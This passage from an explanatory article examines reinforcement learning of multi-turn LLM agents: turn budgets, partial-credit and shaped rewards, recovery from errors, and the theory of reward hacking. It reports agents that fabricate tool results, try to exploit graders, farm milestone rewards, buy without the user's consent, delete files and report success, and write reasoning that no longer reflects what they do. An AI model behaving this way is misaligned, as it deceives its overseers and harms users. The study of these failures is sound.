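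In a question-answering example from Li and colleagues, an agent was asked for the difference in temperature between Beijing and Shanghai. It looked up the weather in Beijing but made up the figures for Shanghai. A language model that judged only whether the final answer was correct gave the agent full reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) identifies this as a general weakness of scoring only the final state, which leaves the intermediate steps unconstrained.

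Rewarding completion regardless of the route is useful when the developer doesn't know the best one. An agent that finds a cheaper connection through another airport loses no reward for departing from a reference plan.

When several routes pass and earn the same reward, which one the model learns depends partly on its earlier habits and partly on how reliably each route leads to a pass. A route that the model already takes often appears in more of the successful attempts, so training reinforces it more often. Reliability matters because $J$ also counts failed attempts, so two trajectories can have equal rewards while the policies that produce them have different values of $J$. For example, an agent that always asks before buying earns the same reward of 1 when it succeeds, but under a turn limit it may succeed less often.

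Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, give some idea of what a turn is worth. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters in TextWorld, a text adventure game, on quests that take four steps if the agent makes no mistakes. They varied the interaction budget:

| Maximum turns | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|
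| 6 | 5% | 55% |
| 8 | 9% | 73% |
| 12 | 15% | 80% |
| 16 | 17% | 88% |

Cutting the turn budget from 8 to 6 lowered performance by 18 percentage points, or 9 per turn, while cutting it from 16 to 12 lowered performance by 8 points, or 2 per turn. Wang and Ammanabrolu conclude that performance saturates beyond twice the minimum number of steps, although the agent still gained 15 points between 8 and 16 turns. TextWorld has no user to consult, so these figures are only a rough guide to how much performance an agent would lose by using a turn to ask a question. They do suggest that the loss depends heavily on how tight the budget is.

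Training for completion can favour asking some questions. If the user wrote "next Friday" and the program checks the dates, asking which Friday could raise the agent's chance of passing by far more than 9 points. A request for consent is different, because the answer "yes, buy it" doesn't affect anything the booking program checks. So an agent trained this way may learn to ask about dates and not to ask about refunds.

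### More turns, more openings for a shortcut

A 50-turn attempt gives an agent many more opportunities for reward hacking than a single reply does. The following calculation illustrates the effect and isn't an estimate of how often agents cheat. Suppose the agent has a 0.5% chance on each turn of coming across a shortcut, such as a test file it can edit. The chance is the same on every turn and independent of what came before, the agent always takes the shortcut, and the grader always accepts the result. The share of attempts with a shortcut is then

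$$1 - 0.995^{50} \approx 22\%.$$

The agent that gets each step right 95% of the time, taking one turn per step, completes a 20-step plan honestly in 36% of attempts and with a shortcut in 9.5%. On a 50-step plan, honest completions fall to 7.7% of attempts, and completions with a shortcut are more common. The two rates cross at about 36 turns, because each added step lowers the chance of honest success and can only raise the chance that the agent has met a shortcut.

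Group-based training magnifies the difference. Under the same assumptions, about 87% of groups of eight 50-turn attempts contain a shortcut, while 47% contain an honest success. If one attempt in a group passes by a shortcut and the seven honest attempts fail, the average reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The shortcut then gets an advantage of +2.65, about twice what each pass got in the trip example, and the honest attempts get −0.38 each. The group therefore trains the agent only toward the shortcut, whereas it would have had no training effect if all eight attempts had failed.

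Of the four assumptions, the ones about the grader and about luck are the least realistic. *SWE-Marathon* (2026), a benchmark of software projects that take agents hours, found no exploit that earned a reward, though agents tried to exploit the grader on 15 of the 20 tasks its developers audited. Several of those exploits took more than 30 or 40 steps, so the agents weren't simply finding them by chance. Shortcuts also cluster in particular tasks. *SWE-Marathon* cites an audit called TerminalWrench, which found that agents could cheat the grader in over 15% of tasks across five benchmarks of command-line work.

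Long tasks do, however, make cheating less work than an honest attempt. On *SWE-Marathon*, attempted exploits used 5% to 45% as many tokens as honest attempts at the same task. Any discount on late rewards adds to that advantage. Feng and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.95, which reduces a reward of 1 to 0.77 after five turns and 0.08 after fifty.

### Paying for part of a plan

The obvious answer to level ground is to build a slope by giving credit for partial success. Zhu and colleagues tested how much that matters with Planner-R1, their travel-planning agent. A plan has to be in a valid format, meet commonsense constraints that the user never mentions (no overlapping journeys, for instance) and meet the hard constraints in the user's request. The reward is

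$$r = r_{\text{schema}}\big(\lambda_1 r_{\text{cs}}^{\text{micro}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{hard}}^{\text{micro}} + \lambda_3 r_{\text{cs}}^{\text{macro}} + \lambda_4 r_{\text{hard}}^{\text{macro}} + \lambda_5 r_{\text{pass}}\big).$$

The first factor is 1 for a valid format and 0 otherwise. The "micro" terms are the fractions of commonsense and hard constraints that the plan meets. Each "macro" term is 1 only if the plan meets all constraints of that kind, and $r_{\text{pass}}$ is 1 only if the plan meets all constraints of both kinds. Setting some of the weights $\lambda$ to zero makes the reward sparser.

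If a plan meets all eight commonsense constraints but only four of the five hard constraints, its reward is $1 + 0.8 + 1 = 2.8$ out of 5 when all five weights are 1. If the first two weights are set to 0, its reward is 1 out of 3. If only the final weight is kept, its reward is 0.

Zhu and colleagues trained models with 8 and 32 billion parameters on 180 requests, with five runs for each reward. These are the average shares of test requests that the agents met in full after 500 training steps, with 95% confidence intervals:

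| Reward | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0% | 0.6% |
| All five terms | 39.9% ± 4.3 | 42.3% ± 8.0 |
| Whole categories and full pass | 13.3% ± 23.2 | 44.1% ± 9.4 |
| Full pass only | 0% | 44.3% ± 14.1 |
| Curriculum, from all terms to full pass only | 27.1% ± 12.6 | 47.0% ± 6.9 |

The smaller model depended on partial credit. All five of its runs on the sparsest reward ended at zero, as did three of five on the middle one. Zhu and colleagues call these runs collapses, but the untrained model also scored zero on every measure in the test, including valid format, so it may never have left the flat part of the reward landscape. The graded reward could give credit as soon as a plan in valid format turned up by chance, while the sparsest reward gave credit only if the plan was also flawless.

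The larger model started with a success rate of 0.6%, so at least 95% of groups of eight attempts would fail entirely. It still reached 44.3% with the sparsest reward, so the few groups that included a success were evidently enough for it to learn. Sparse rewards therefore pose a serious risk of preventing learning in some models, but they don't always prevent it, and a small difference in starting ability can determine whether a model improves.

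Zhu and colleagues argue that all these weightings keep the same optimal policy. This is true for an agent that can meet every constraint on every request, since a perfect plan gets full marks under any of them. It may not be true for the best policy that a limited model can reach. With all five terms, an agent that passes half the time and otherwise produces an invalid plan averages 2.5. An agent that always misses a single hard constraint averages 2.8, although it never produces an acceptable trip. The larger model's results may show this effect. Training on all five terms led it to meet 74.2% of hard constraints, against 60.8% with the sparsest reward, but its plans passed in full no more often. Results varied widely between runs, so this could be chance.

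**Complete tool use.** Li and colleagues went further and left the final answer out of the reward altogether. Their method, RLTR, trains a planner to gather information with search and code tools, and a separate, untrained model writes the answer. The planner's reward is

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{comp}} + R_{\text{repeat}} + R_{\text{error}},$$

or −1 if the format is invalid. To get $R_{\text{comp}}$, a language model judges several times whether the tool calls were sufficient for the request, and the method averages its verdicts of 0 or 1. The other two terms are penalties for repeating the previous call and for incorrect calls. In the weather example, this reward caught the missing search for Shanghai.

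With an 8-billion-parameter planner, the agent made complete tool calls on 82.7% of ordinary requests, compared with 69.6% after training the whole agent on the correctness of its answers. Some of that gain is expected, because the planner was trained for completeness. Better evidence comes from 855 Chinese questions with known answers, where the share of answers that were correct rose from 45.2% to 51.6%. An equal mix of the completeness and correctness rewards reached only 47.6%.

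Li and colleagues also had people label 925 attempts as correct or incorrect. Verdicts on tool use matched these labels 74.6% of the time, and verdicts on the answer matched 65.3% of the time. The better reward was therefore wrong on about one attempt in four, even though the judge was larger than the one used in training.

An agent can also make all the right tool calls and then ignore the results, which *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* calls tool-call hacking. *OpenReward* (2025), which trains models to judge long pieces of work using tools, guards against empty calls by rewarding tool use only if the final judgment is correct. The models searched too much when tool use was rewarded regardless of the judgment, and searched lazily when only the judgment was rewarded. Checking the judgment requires a known answer, though, and Li and colleagues report that only about 1% of their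 real requests have one.

**Milestones.** Wang and Ammanabrolu compared three reward schedules by training a 7-billion-parameter model on another set of TextWorld quests. The first schedule rewarded the model only at the end, after about ten steps on average, the second about every three steps, and the third at nearly every step. They trained the model with PPO and with RLOO, which uses the average reward of the agent's other attempts as the baseline.

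| Average steps per reward | PPO | RLOO |
|---|---|---|
| 10.2 | 41% | 35% |
| 2.9 | 29% | 55% |
| 1.2 | 58% | 55% |

More frequent rewards beat the sparse schedule in three of the four comparisons. In the fourth, PPO with a reward every three steps scored 12 points below PPO with a single reward and no better than the untrained model. Wang and Ammanabrolu warn that badly designed intermediate rewards can mislead an agent, and this result shows that adding milestones can lower scores even when the game itself supplies them.

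A curriculum can leave the reward unchanged and start the agent on shorter tasks, where it is closer to success. Planner-R1's curriculum changed the reward's density but not the length of the trips, and it gave no significant benefit. Wang and Ammanabrolu's experiments are more relevant to task length, though they tested agents on longer quests without training them further on those quests. Training on four-step quests in two rooms raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's success on eight-step quests in four rooms from 1% to 12%. Training on four-step quests in eight rooms raised it to 21%, and training directly on the eight-step quests raised it to 59%.

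Short tasks are a poor substitute for long ones but could be good preparation for them. At a 1% success rate, 92% of groups of eight attempts would fail entirely, compared with 36% at a 12% success rate. Demonstrations can have a larger effect. Sixty worked solutions to four-step quests brought the model to 53% success on eight-step quests, and reinforcement learning with 400 attempts added another 6 points.

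### Milestones that an agent can farm

Suppose a developer adds 0.3 to the trip agent's reward for every booking, on top of 1 for a finished trip within budget. An agent that books only the flights and the hotel earns 1.6. But some fares allow free cancellation, and an agent that books and cancels such a fare ten times uses all 20 turns and earns 3.0 without completing a trip. Ignoring the turns needed for searching, the best policy is to book and cancel nine times, then book the flights and the hotel in the last two turns, for a total of 4.3.

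This problem predates language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping* (1998), Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal but didn't penalise it for driving away. It rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a similar problem in robot football, where a robot can earn more reward by touching the ball repeatedly than by scoring.

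*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) rewards language-model agents for following a good workflow, which includes trying a fix, testing it and trying again. A language model judges whether the agent meets some of these requirements, and an agent can mislead this judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which added rewards are safe. Adding intermediate rewards to guide learning is called reward shaping. Their solution starts from a potential, a function $\Phi$ that gives every state $s$ a number, such as an estimate of progress. For a move from state $s$ to state $s'$, the extra reward is

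$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The agent earns something for progress and pays it back if it undoes that progress. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0),$$

because every term between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The starting value $\Phi(s_0)$ is the same whatever the agent does. If the final term is also the same for every attempt, shaping shifts the expected reward of every policy by an equal amount, so the best policy remains the best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) notes that this holds whatever the environment's dynamics.

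Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward that depends on transitions between states can make a worse policy optimal, unless the developer knows more about the task.

Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the theorem with a small version of the bicycle problem. Each move gives a reward of $-1$, and reaching the goal gives 100. If each move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, one move forward and one back give a total of $+2 - 1 = +1$, so an agent with no time limit gets the most reward by going back and forth for ever. If the bonus instead comes from a potential that rises by 3 with each position towards the goal, the move back loses an extra 3, and the two moves total $+2 - 4 = -2$.

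For the trip, the potential could be 0.3 when the agent holds either the flights or the hotel and 0.6 when it holds both. Booking a flight then earns 0.3 and cancelling it loses 0.3. If the agent runs out of turns with only a flight booked and keeps the 0.3, the ranking of policies can still change. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, gives the standard remedy, which is to set the potential to zero in every final state. The agent then loses any reward it has accumulated from the potential when the attempt ends. With $\gamma = 1$, every failed attempt totals 0 and every pass totals 1, the same as without the potential.

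Safe shaping therefore doesn't help GRPO when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO uses only each attempt's total reward. If eight attempts fail, their shaped totals are still equal, and the model learns nothing from the group. Safe shaping can help PPO, because its critic can credit a turn before the final result is known. Zhu and colleagues trained Planner-R1's smaller model with GRPO, and the partial credit that rescued it worked because it ranked some failures above others, which meant giving up the theorem's guarantee. Planner-R1 avoids farming more simply, by scoring the finished plan once.

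Another partial safeguard is to score individual steps only with penalties. *Lean4AgenticRL* checks each tool call and subtracts a point if the command is a repeat or does nothing. *HIPIF* (2026), which trains agents to set themselves subgoals, penalises only steps that the environment shows to be clearly wrong. An agent can't raise its score by accumulating penalties, but it can avoid them by doing less, so the reward for finishing has to stay large enough to outweigh the risk of being penalised.

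Another approach changes how step scores are combined. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) describes work on reasoning models that attributed much of the hacking of process rewards to summing them across steps. If three steps score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, adding a superfluous step worth 0.9 raises the sum from 2.0 to 2.9 but leaves the minimum at 0.3. Using the minimum of the future rewards instead of their sum substantially reduced the hacking.

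Potential-based shaping doesn't change which policy is best under the original reward, and that policy may not be one the user would choose. Suppose the developer counts the user's approval as progress and adds 0.2 to the potential once the agent has it. The agent gains 0.2 for asking and loses it when the attempt ends, so its total is the same as if it had never asked. Under a tight turn limit, buying at once is still the better policy. To change that, the developer has to make approval count towards the final score.

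## What do agents trained this way do better, and what gets worse?

An outcome reward gives the same score to an agent that makes no mistakes and one that makes mistakes but fixes them. Training can therefore raise the success rate because the agent makes fewer mistakes or only because it gets better at fixing them, and researchers have to look at individual turns to tell which.

### Fewer guesses and more persistence

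Chen and colleagues compared their AppWorld agent's attempts at a set of validation tasks before and after training:

| Behaviour | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Code errors per turn | 0.23 | 0.082 |
| Multiple code blocks submitted at once, per turn | 0.080 | 0.013 |
| Documentation look-ups per attempt | 3.0 | 4.7 |
| "Assume" and related words per attempt | 0.68 | 0.024 |
| The word "dummy" per attempt | 0.18 | 0.029 |
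| Frequency of giving up after a failed call | 0.23 | 0.076 |

"Dummy" usually meant that the agent had made up a password instead of looking it up. In one task, the agent had to remind the user's roommates about old payment requests. The untrained model assumed who the roommates were and reminded the wrong people. The trained agent looked them up in the phone's contacts.

The reward didn't directly score how the agent used documentation or passwords. The agent picked up these habits because guessing made it fail the tests, which also check for unwanted changes. This kind of training wouldn't stop the trip agent from buying without asking, because doing so never makes it fail a test.

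The word counts are weak evidence, since an agent can still make assumptions without writing "assuming". The drop in code errors is more convincing.

### More attempts and more turns

Training could raise success by making an agent more reliable at tasks it could already sometimes do, or by bringing new tasks within its reach. Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, introduced a measure to separate the two. Pass@(K,T) is the probability that at least one of $K$ independent attempts succeeds when each may last at most $T$ turns. If $c$ of $n$ recorded attempts succeeded within $T$ turns, the estimate is

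$$\text{Pass@}(K,T) = 1 - \binom{n-c}{K}\Big/\binom{n}{K}.$$

An agent that succeeds in 2 of 10 attempts scores 20% for $K=1$ and 78% for $K=5$. A large $K$ shows whether the agent can do the task at all, while a larger $T$ shows what it gains from interaction. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, an agent must first search for the director's name and then search for that person's nationality. Repeating a single search many times can't replace the second one.

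In earlier studies of maths questions, untrained models caught up with trained ones when given many attempts per question, which suggested that reinforcement learning mostly made existing solutions more likely. But on questions that need two chained searches, Zhai and colleagues found that the trained agent was still ahead after 64 attempts per question. It solved 81 of 100 questions, compared with 77 for the untrained model and 73 for a model fine-tuned on demonstrations for the same training problems.

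The trained agent's lead over the untrained model is small. It gained five questions that the untrained model never solved and lost one. On maths questions, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three. Its lead over the model fine-tuned on demonstrations is clearer, with nine questions gained and one lost.

Stronger evidence comes from *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (November 2026), by Zhu and colleagues, a different team from Planner-R1's. They trained models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, on four benchmarks. In DeepCoder-MT, the agent submits a program, sees which tests fail and revises it. BFCL tests calls to software tools, InterCode-SQL tests database queries, and FrozenLake is a grid that the agent must cross without falling into holes. The trained agents stayed ahead of the untrained models as the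 number of attempts, $K$, rose to 128.

Then they held $K$ at 8 and cut the number of turns. For the larger model, these are the shares of tasks solved in at least one of the eight attempts:

| Benchmark (full budget) | Untrained, quarter budget | GRPO, quarter budget | Untrained, full budget | GRPO, full budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (70 turns) | 34.0% | 31.9% | 58.5% | 78.0% |
| DeepCoder-MT (10 turns) | 42.8% | 31.5% | 56.8% | 66.5% |
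| BFCL (24 turns) | 4.8% | 3.8% | 37.8% | 45.0% |
| InterCode-SQL (10 turns) | 29.8% | 27.0% | 40.8% | 49.4% |

The trained agent scored 7 to 20 points higher than the comparison model when it had all its turns, but with a quarter of them it scored lower on every benchmark, by 11 points on DeepCoder-MT. A short turn limit makes some FrozenLake and BFCL tasks impossible, but Zhu and colleagues calculated the highest score still achievable, and both models scored well below it. On DeepCoder-MT and InterCode-SQL, an agent can in principle succeed with its first submission.

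### Two models in the same position

Zhu and colleagues looked for the source of the gains by putting the 4-billion-parameter model in identical situations before and after training. They drew half the situations from each version's attempts, sampled 16 next actions from each version, and compared the average quality. They could do this only where a single step can be scored reliably. In FrozenLake, an exact calculation gives the value of each move if the agent plays perfectly afterwards. In DeepCoder-MT, the score is the share of tests that the submitted program passes.

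| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| Trained model's step was better, all situations | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| Trained model's step was better, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
| Task completed from an error, untrained | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Task completed from an error, trained | 38.5% | 51.3% |

Training made the agent much better at dealing with mistakes, but it didn't improve the average step and may have made it slightly worse. The trained model also tended to do worse than the untrained one early in an attempt and better later.

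Zhu and colleagues created these errors artificially, using a random bad move in FrozenLake and a weaker model's code edits in DeepCoder-MT. They describe these errors as proxies, but they found a similar gap with real mistakes in 191 BFCL attempts that had reached a faulty tool call. The trained model corrected 41.4% of these calls in its next action, compared with 27.2% for the untrained model. This is consistent with the trained model giving up less often on AppWorld. Recovering from errors is useful because language models tend to make more errors when their earlier ones are in their context, and *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) found that telling them to check their work doesn't fully fix this.

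Better recovery also explains why the gains disappear when agents have few turns. Suppose an untrained model's first program passes 30% of the time, and each later revision has a 5% chance of fixing a failure. A trained model's first program passes 20% of the time, but each revision has a 12% chance of fixing a failure. The untrained model leads after one turn, but after three turns they are about level, with the untrained model at 37% and the trained model at 38%. After ten turns, the trained model leads by 75% to 56%.

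An outcome reward gives the agent little reason to make each step good, since submitting a rough draft to see which tests fail uses only one turn. During training on DeepCoder-MT, Zhu and colleagues found that the reward for whole trajectories rose by 0.331 while the average score of single steps fell by 0.097.

The step score probably makes the decline look somewhat worse than it is, because it doesn't count the information a draft brings back and was measured only in situations from the untrained model's attempts. On AppWorld, errors per turn fell by nearly two-thirds. This is compatible with the decline because Chen and colleagues measured each agent in its own attempts, where reading the documentation first makes later turns easier. Reading first also uses up turns, so it would help less under a tight turn limit.

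An agent can also succeed more often by combining ordinary steps more consistently, because small gains in consistency multiply over a long plan. Zhu and colleagues found signs of this on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The untrained model assigned the trained agent's individual actions probabilities fairly close to those it assigned its own actions. But the trained model assigned the trained agent's complete successful attempts far higher probabilities than the untrained model did. The probabilities for complete attempts include the agent's written reasoning and those for single actions don't, so a change in writing style may account for part of the gap.

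### Actions that cannot be undone

The ability to recover from mistakes only helps when they can be corrected. A bad program in DeepCoder-MT uses up one turn. The trip agent that booked the wrong dates could cancel for free, but if it booked non-refundable fares the same way, the user would pay for every mistake.

*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to reverse them. Some, such as reading a file, change nothing, and some can be reversed exactly. Others can only be compensated for at some loss, and some are permanent. After an action of the last two kinds, a better model or planner can't remove the loss, so developers have to change the tools or schedule irreversible steps late. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) adds that an early irreversible action limits every later correction. Zhu and colleagues found that the trained model's early steps were its weakest relative to the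 untrained model's.

The researchers inferred the danger for financial and database work from these results but did not directly measure the damage from irreversible actions. Their main scores also count a task as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, whereas a user who asks an agent to transfer money gets one attempt.

Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player can push boxes but not pull them back, is a more direct test. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a half-billion-parameter model on it. The model reached 20.3% success with reinforcement learning and 74.6% by imitating solutions found by an exhaustive search. On a slippery version of FrozenLake, the two methods scored almost the same, with 21.8% for reinforcement learning and 23% for imitation. The imitating model had 1,000 examples from a perfect planner, which few real tasks can offer, so the Sokoban gap can't be attributed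 to irreversibility alone.

Strong models also take irreversible steps too readily. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of whether agents refrain from acting when they should, one instruction was to archive a file and then delete everything in the documents folder. Google's Gemini 3 Flash followed the instruction without asking, deleted the archive it had just made, and reported success. The test doesn't show whether training for completion caused this.

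### Training with a changing budget

Zhu and colleagues' remedy, BudgetMix RL, keeps the reward the same but varies the number of turns the agent is allowed. For each group of attempts, the software picks a turn limit at random from 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% of the full limit. The prompt includes the turn limit and how many turns remain. An attempt that runs out of turns before succeeding gets zero reward. When the limit is low, the agent has to make better early decisions because it can't rely on fixing mistakes later. It still gets practice at long tasks when the limit is high.

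With GRPO and the 8-billion-parameter model, success at a quarter of the budget rose from 31.9% to 40.8% on FrozenLake, from 31.5% to 45.5% on DeepCoder-MT, from 3.8% to 10.5% on BFCL and from 27.0% to 33.1% on InterCode-SQL. All four scores are above the untrained model's. Averaged over both model sizes and three training algorithms (GRPO, GiGPO and PPO), the gain over standard training was 7.5 points at a quarter of the budget, 5.3 at half, 4.0 at three quarters and 1.3 at the full budget. The quality of single steps held steady or rose slightly during training.

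This change takes little effort and helps consistently, but it only addresses wasted turns. BudgetMix makes a slow success less likely to earn a reward, and it doesn't distinguish reversible mistakes from irreversible ones. It could make the trip agent plan its first booking more carefully but be less likely to ask before making it, because each question uses a larger share of the turns when fewer are available.

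Rewarding good steps directly also helped in FrozenLake, keeping performance steadier when turns were short. Zhu and colleagues could calculate the value of every move there. On BFCL, where no such calculation exists, even GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong OpenAI model, could not judge steps reliably enough to give the same benefit.

### Training on single steps

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Task Reasoning LLM Agents for Multi-turn Task Planning*, went further and trained an agent without having it attempt whole tasks. Working at Mitsubishi Electric Research Laboratories, they used a cooking simulation in which an agent assembles burgers. They collected about 100 successful attempts per dish from a model with 70 billion parameters, keeping the shortest ones. They first trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to imitate these attempts. They then used GRPO to train it on one situation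 at a time, rewarding it mainly for choosing the same action as the larger model.

| Dish (longest plan) | Expert, 70 billion | Small model after imitation | Small model after single-step GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burger (10 steps) | 53% | 30% | 73% |
| Cheeseburger (15 steps) | 73% | 57% | 70% |
| Double cheeseburger (23 steps) | 20% | 13% | 30% |

The small model also finished in fewer steps. Its successful attempts at the double cheeseburger averaged 20 steps, compared with 27 after imitation alone.

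Hu and colleagues give a mathematical argument for this. The chance of finishing in the minimum number of steps is a product of the chances of choosing correctly at each step, so improving the steps should improve the whole. Their theorem for new situations is much weaker. With $n$ steps left, it guarantees

$$P_{\text{trained}} \ge P_{\text{before}} - 4\delta n,$$

where $\delta$ limits how much the model's choices may differ between a new situation and a similar one from training. Even if $\delta$ is only 0.01, the bound allows a drop of 92 percentage points over 23 steps. The theorem never guarantees an improvement, and it counts any detour as a failure, so it doesn't cover recovery from mistakes. The experiments are better evidence, though they used only ten test kitchens per dish and included no agent trained on whole attempts for comparison.

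MERL's result is compatible with Zhu and colleagues' findings, because an agent can complete more plans either by making fewer mistakes or by repairing more of them. Rewarding each step encourages fewer mistakes, while rewarding completion and allowing plenty of turns seems to encourage repair. But step rewards require someone to know the right step, and the agent may not learn much beyond the examples, as with the model that was trained on plain burgers and never managed to make a cheeseburger.

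### Reasoning that stops mattering

Agents usually write out some reasoning before each action, but an outcome reward doesn't check it. In RAGEN, Wang and colleagues had a model choose between two gambling machines called Dragon and Phoenix. At first it wrote varied guesses about what the names implied. After 150 training steps it wrote almost the same sentence every time, saying it would pick Dragon. The choice was right, because Dragon paid better on average, but the model no longer gave reasons for it. Wang and colleagues call this pattern the Echo Trap. With standard GRPO and PPO, success on the gambling game and Sokoban rose at first and later collapsed.

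Reasoning in Sokoban shrank from 307 tokens per response to 90 over 200 training steps. The reasoning didn't help much, since a model trained without it solved 20.7% of puzzles, against 21.5% with it. Some of the remaining reasoning was false. In one attempt the agent wrote that it had to "push the target", which is impossible, and misdescribed where the box was, but it still got the box into place and earned the reward. As with DeepCoder-MT, the score improved while something it didn't measure got worse. A person who reads an agent's reasoning to check its behaviour could therefore be misled.

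*RAGEN-2* (Wang, Gui and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up, found a version of this problem that is harder to notice. The agent's reasoning stays varied but no longer depends on the task, so a reader couldn't tell which puzzle it belongs to. This "template collapse" appeared before success rates fell. The paper also helps explain how an agent can get worse when all its attempts score the same. The rewards then carry no signal, but other terms in the training objective, such as the KL penalty, keep changing the parameters. Dropping the groups of attempts with the least variation in reward raised a 3-billion-parameter model's Sokoban success under PPO from 12.9% to 28.9%.

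Training doesn't always make an agent's behavior collapse into a few repeated patterns. Chen and colleagues ran their trained AppWorld agent 100 times on one task, and it succeeded 98 times, using 94 different sequences of calls. Its model had 32 billion parameters, and its tasks were far richer than those of the agents that did collapse. Either could explain the difference.

### From small models to frontier systems

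Apart from Chen and colleagues' agent, the models trained in these experiments had at most 8 billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues repeated their budget tests with two other model families and on Terminal-Bench, and the advantage again became unreliable when turns were short. Their finding about single steps comes from only one grid game and one kind of programming task.

It is unclear whether either result holds for larger models. A frontier model whose first program nearly always passes has little to repair, so it might lose much less under a tight budget. But it might also be used on harder tasks, where the same pattern would return. In RAGEN's comparison of model sizes, larger models did much better at gambling and shopping but only slightly better at the grid puzzles. In the Planner-R1 experiments, by contrast, the larger model learned from a reward that produced no learning in the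 smaller one.

Testing a frontier agent the same way would require both the finished model and the version from just before reinforcement learning. Companies rarely release the earlier version, so for now usually only their own staff can make the comparison.

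## Why can the success score rise while the user is worse off?

The trip agent learned to buy without asking because the developer's program left out one of the user's wishes. Every success metric leaves something out, and often this does no harm. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) worked out when an incomplete reward is safe to optimise.

### When a proxy can be hacked

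They compare a true reward, which captures what the user wants, with a proxy, the reward the agent trains on. Each gives every policy $\pi$ an expected value. For a given environment and set of policies, the two rewards are hackable if the set contains policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

$$J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi) < J_{\text{proxy}}(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_{\text{true}}(\pi) > J_{\text{true}}(\pi').$$

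Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the score but leaves the user worse off. If no such pair exists, the rewards are unhackable. A proxy can fail to reflect differences that matter to the user and still be unhackable, as long as it never reverses the user's ranking of two policies.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, a set of rooms the owner prefers never scores lower than a worse set. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the bedroom and kitchen scores 0, although the owner would prefer the two clean rooms.

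The proxy that omits only the kitchen is no longer safe once the robot can act at random. If the robot switches from always cleaning the kitchen to cleaning the attic half the time, its average score rises from 0 to 0.5, while the average value to the owner falls from 1 to 0.5.

Skalse and colleagues' main theorem generalises this. Two rewards are unhackable over a set of policies only if they rank all of those policies identically. The theorem assumes finite numbers of states and actions, and that the set contains an open region, roughly one in which every action probability can move a little in either direction. It excludes trivial rewards, which give every policy in the set the same value.

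The success score and what the user wants can be treated as two rewards. The expected value of each is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, so each increases fastest in one direction in the space of those frequencies. Unless the two directions are the same, some small change to the policy raises the expected success score and leaves the user worse off on average.

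Considering only policies that score close to the maximum doesn't help, because that set also contains an open region. With a finite set of policies, there is always a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) slightly corrects this result by requiring that the policies' action frequencies not all lie on one line, because along a line two non-trivial rewards either agree completely or disagree completely.

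Language models fall between these cases. They draw their actions at random, so they aren't limited to a finite list of policies. But a long task has far more possible histories than a model has parameters, even if it has billions, so the model can't adjust its probabilities independently in every situation. Its policies therefore don't fill an open region. Skalse and colleagues show that either result can hold for infinite sets without such a region.

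Suppose an agent that always asks before buying completes 50% of trips, all with the user's approval, while an agent that never asks completes 70%, half of them with a purchase the user would have refused. Switching to the second agent raises the success score from 50% to 70% but lowers the share of trips the user is happy with from 50% to 35%.

A hackable reward can still be useful, because the definition includes any disagreement between the proxy's and the true reward's rankings of policies, even policies that training would never find. Skalse and colleagues give the example of an agent learning to wash dishes, which is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way, so it hardly matters that a dishwashing score would undervalue doing so. They also describe a pattern in which the proxy and the true reward rise together until the true reward suddenly collapses. In earlier experiments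 they cite, hand-built proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to break down when people start using it to control things. Goodhart's law is now usually shortened to the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it.

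In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, the score is the true value plus random error, so choosing the highest score partly selects for luck. Suppose a developer has a coding agent write 100 versions of a program and keeps the one that does best on a noisy speed test. If true speed and noise are normally distributed and vary by the same amount, a version that scores 2 points above average is only about 1 point better, though still a good choice. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors cause only this mild shortfall. But if extreme errors are sufficiently more common than extreme quality, results get worse as scores rise among the very highest scores.

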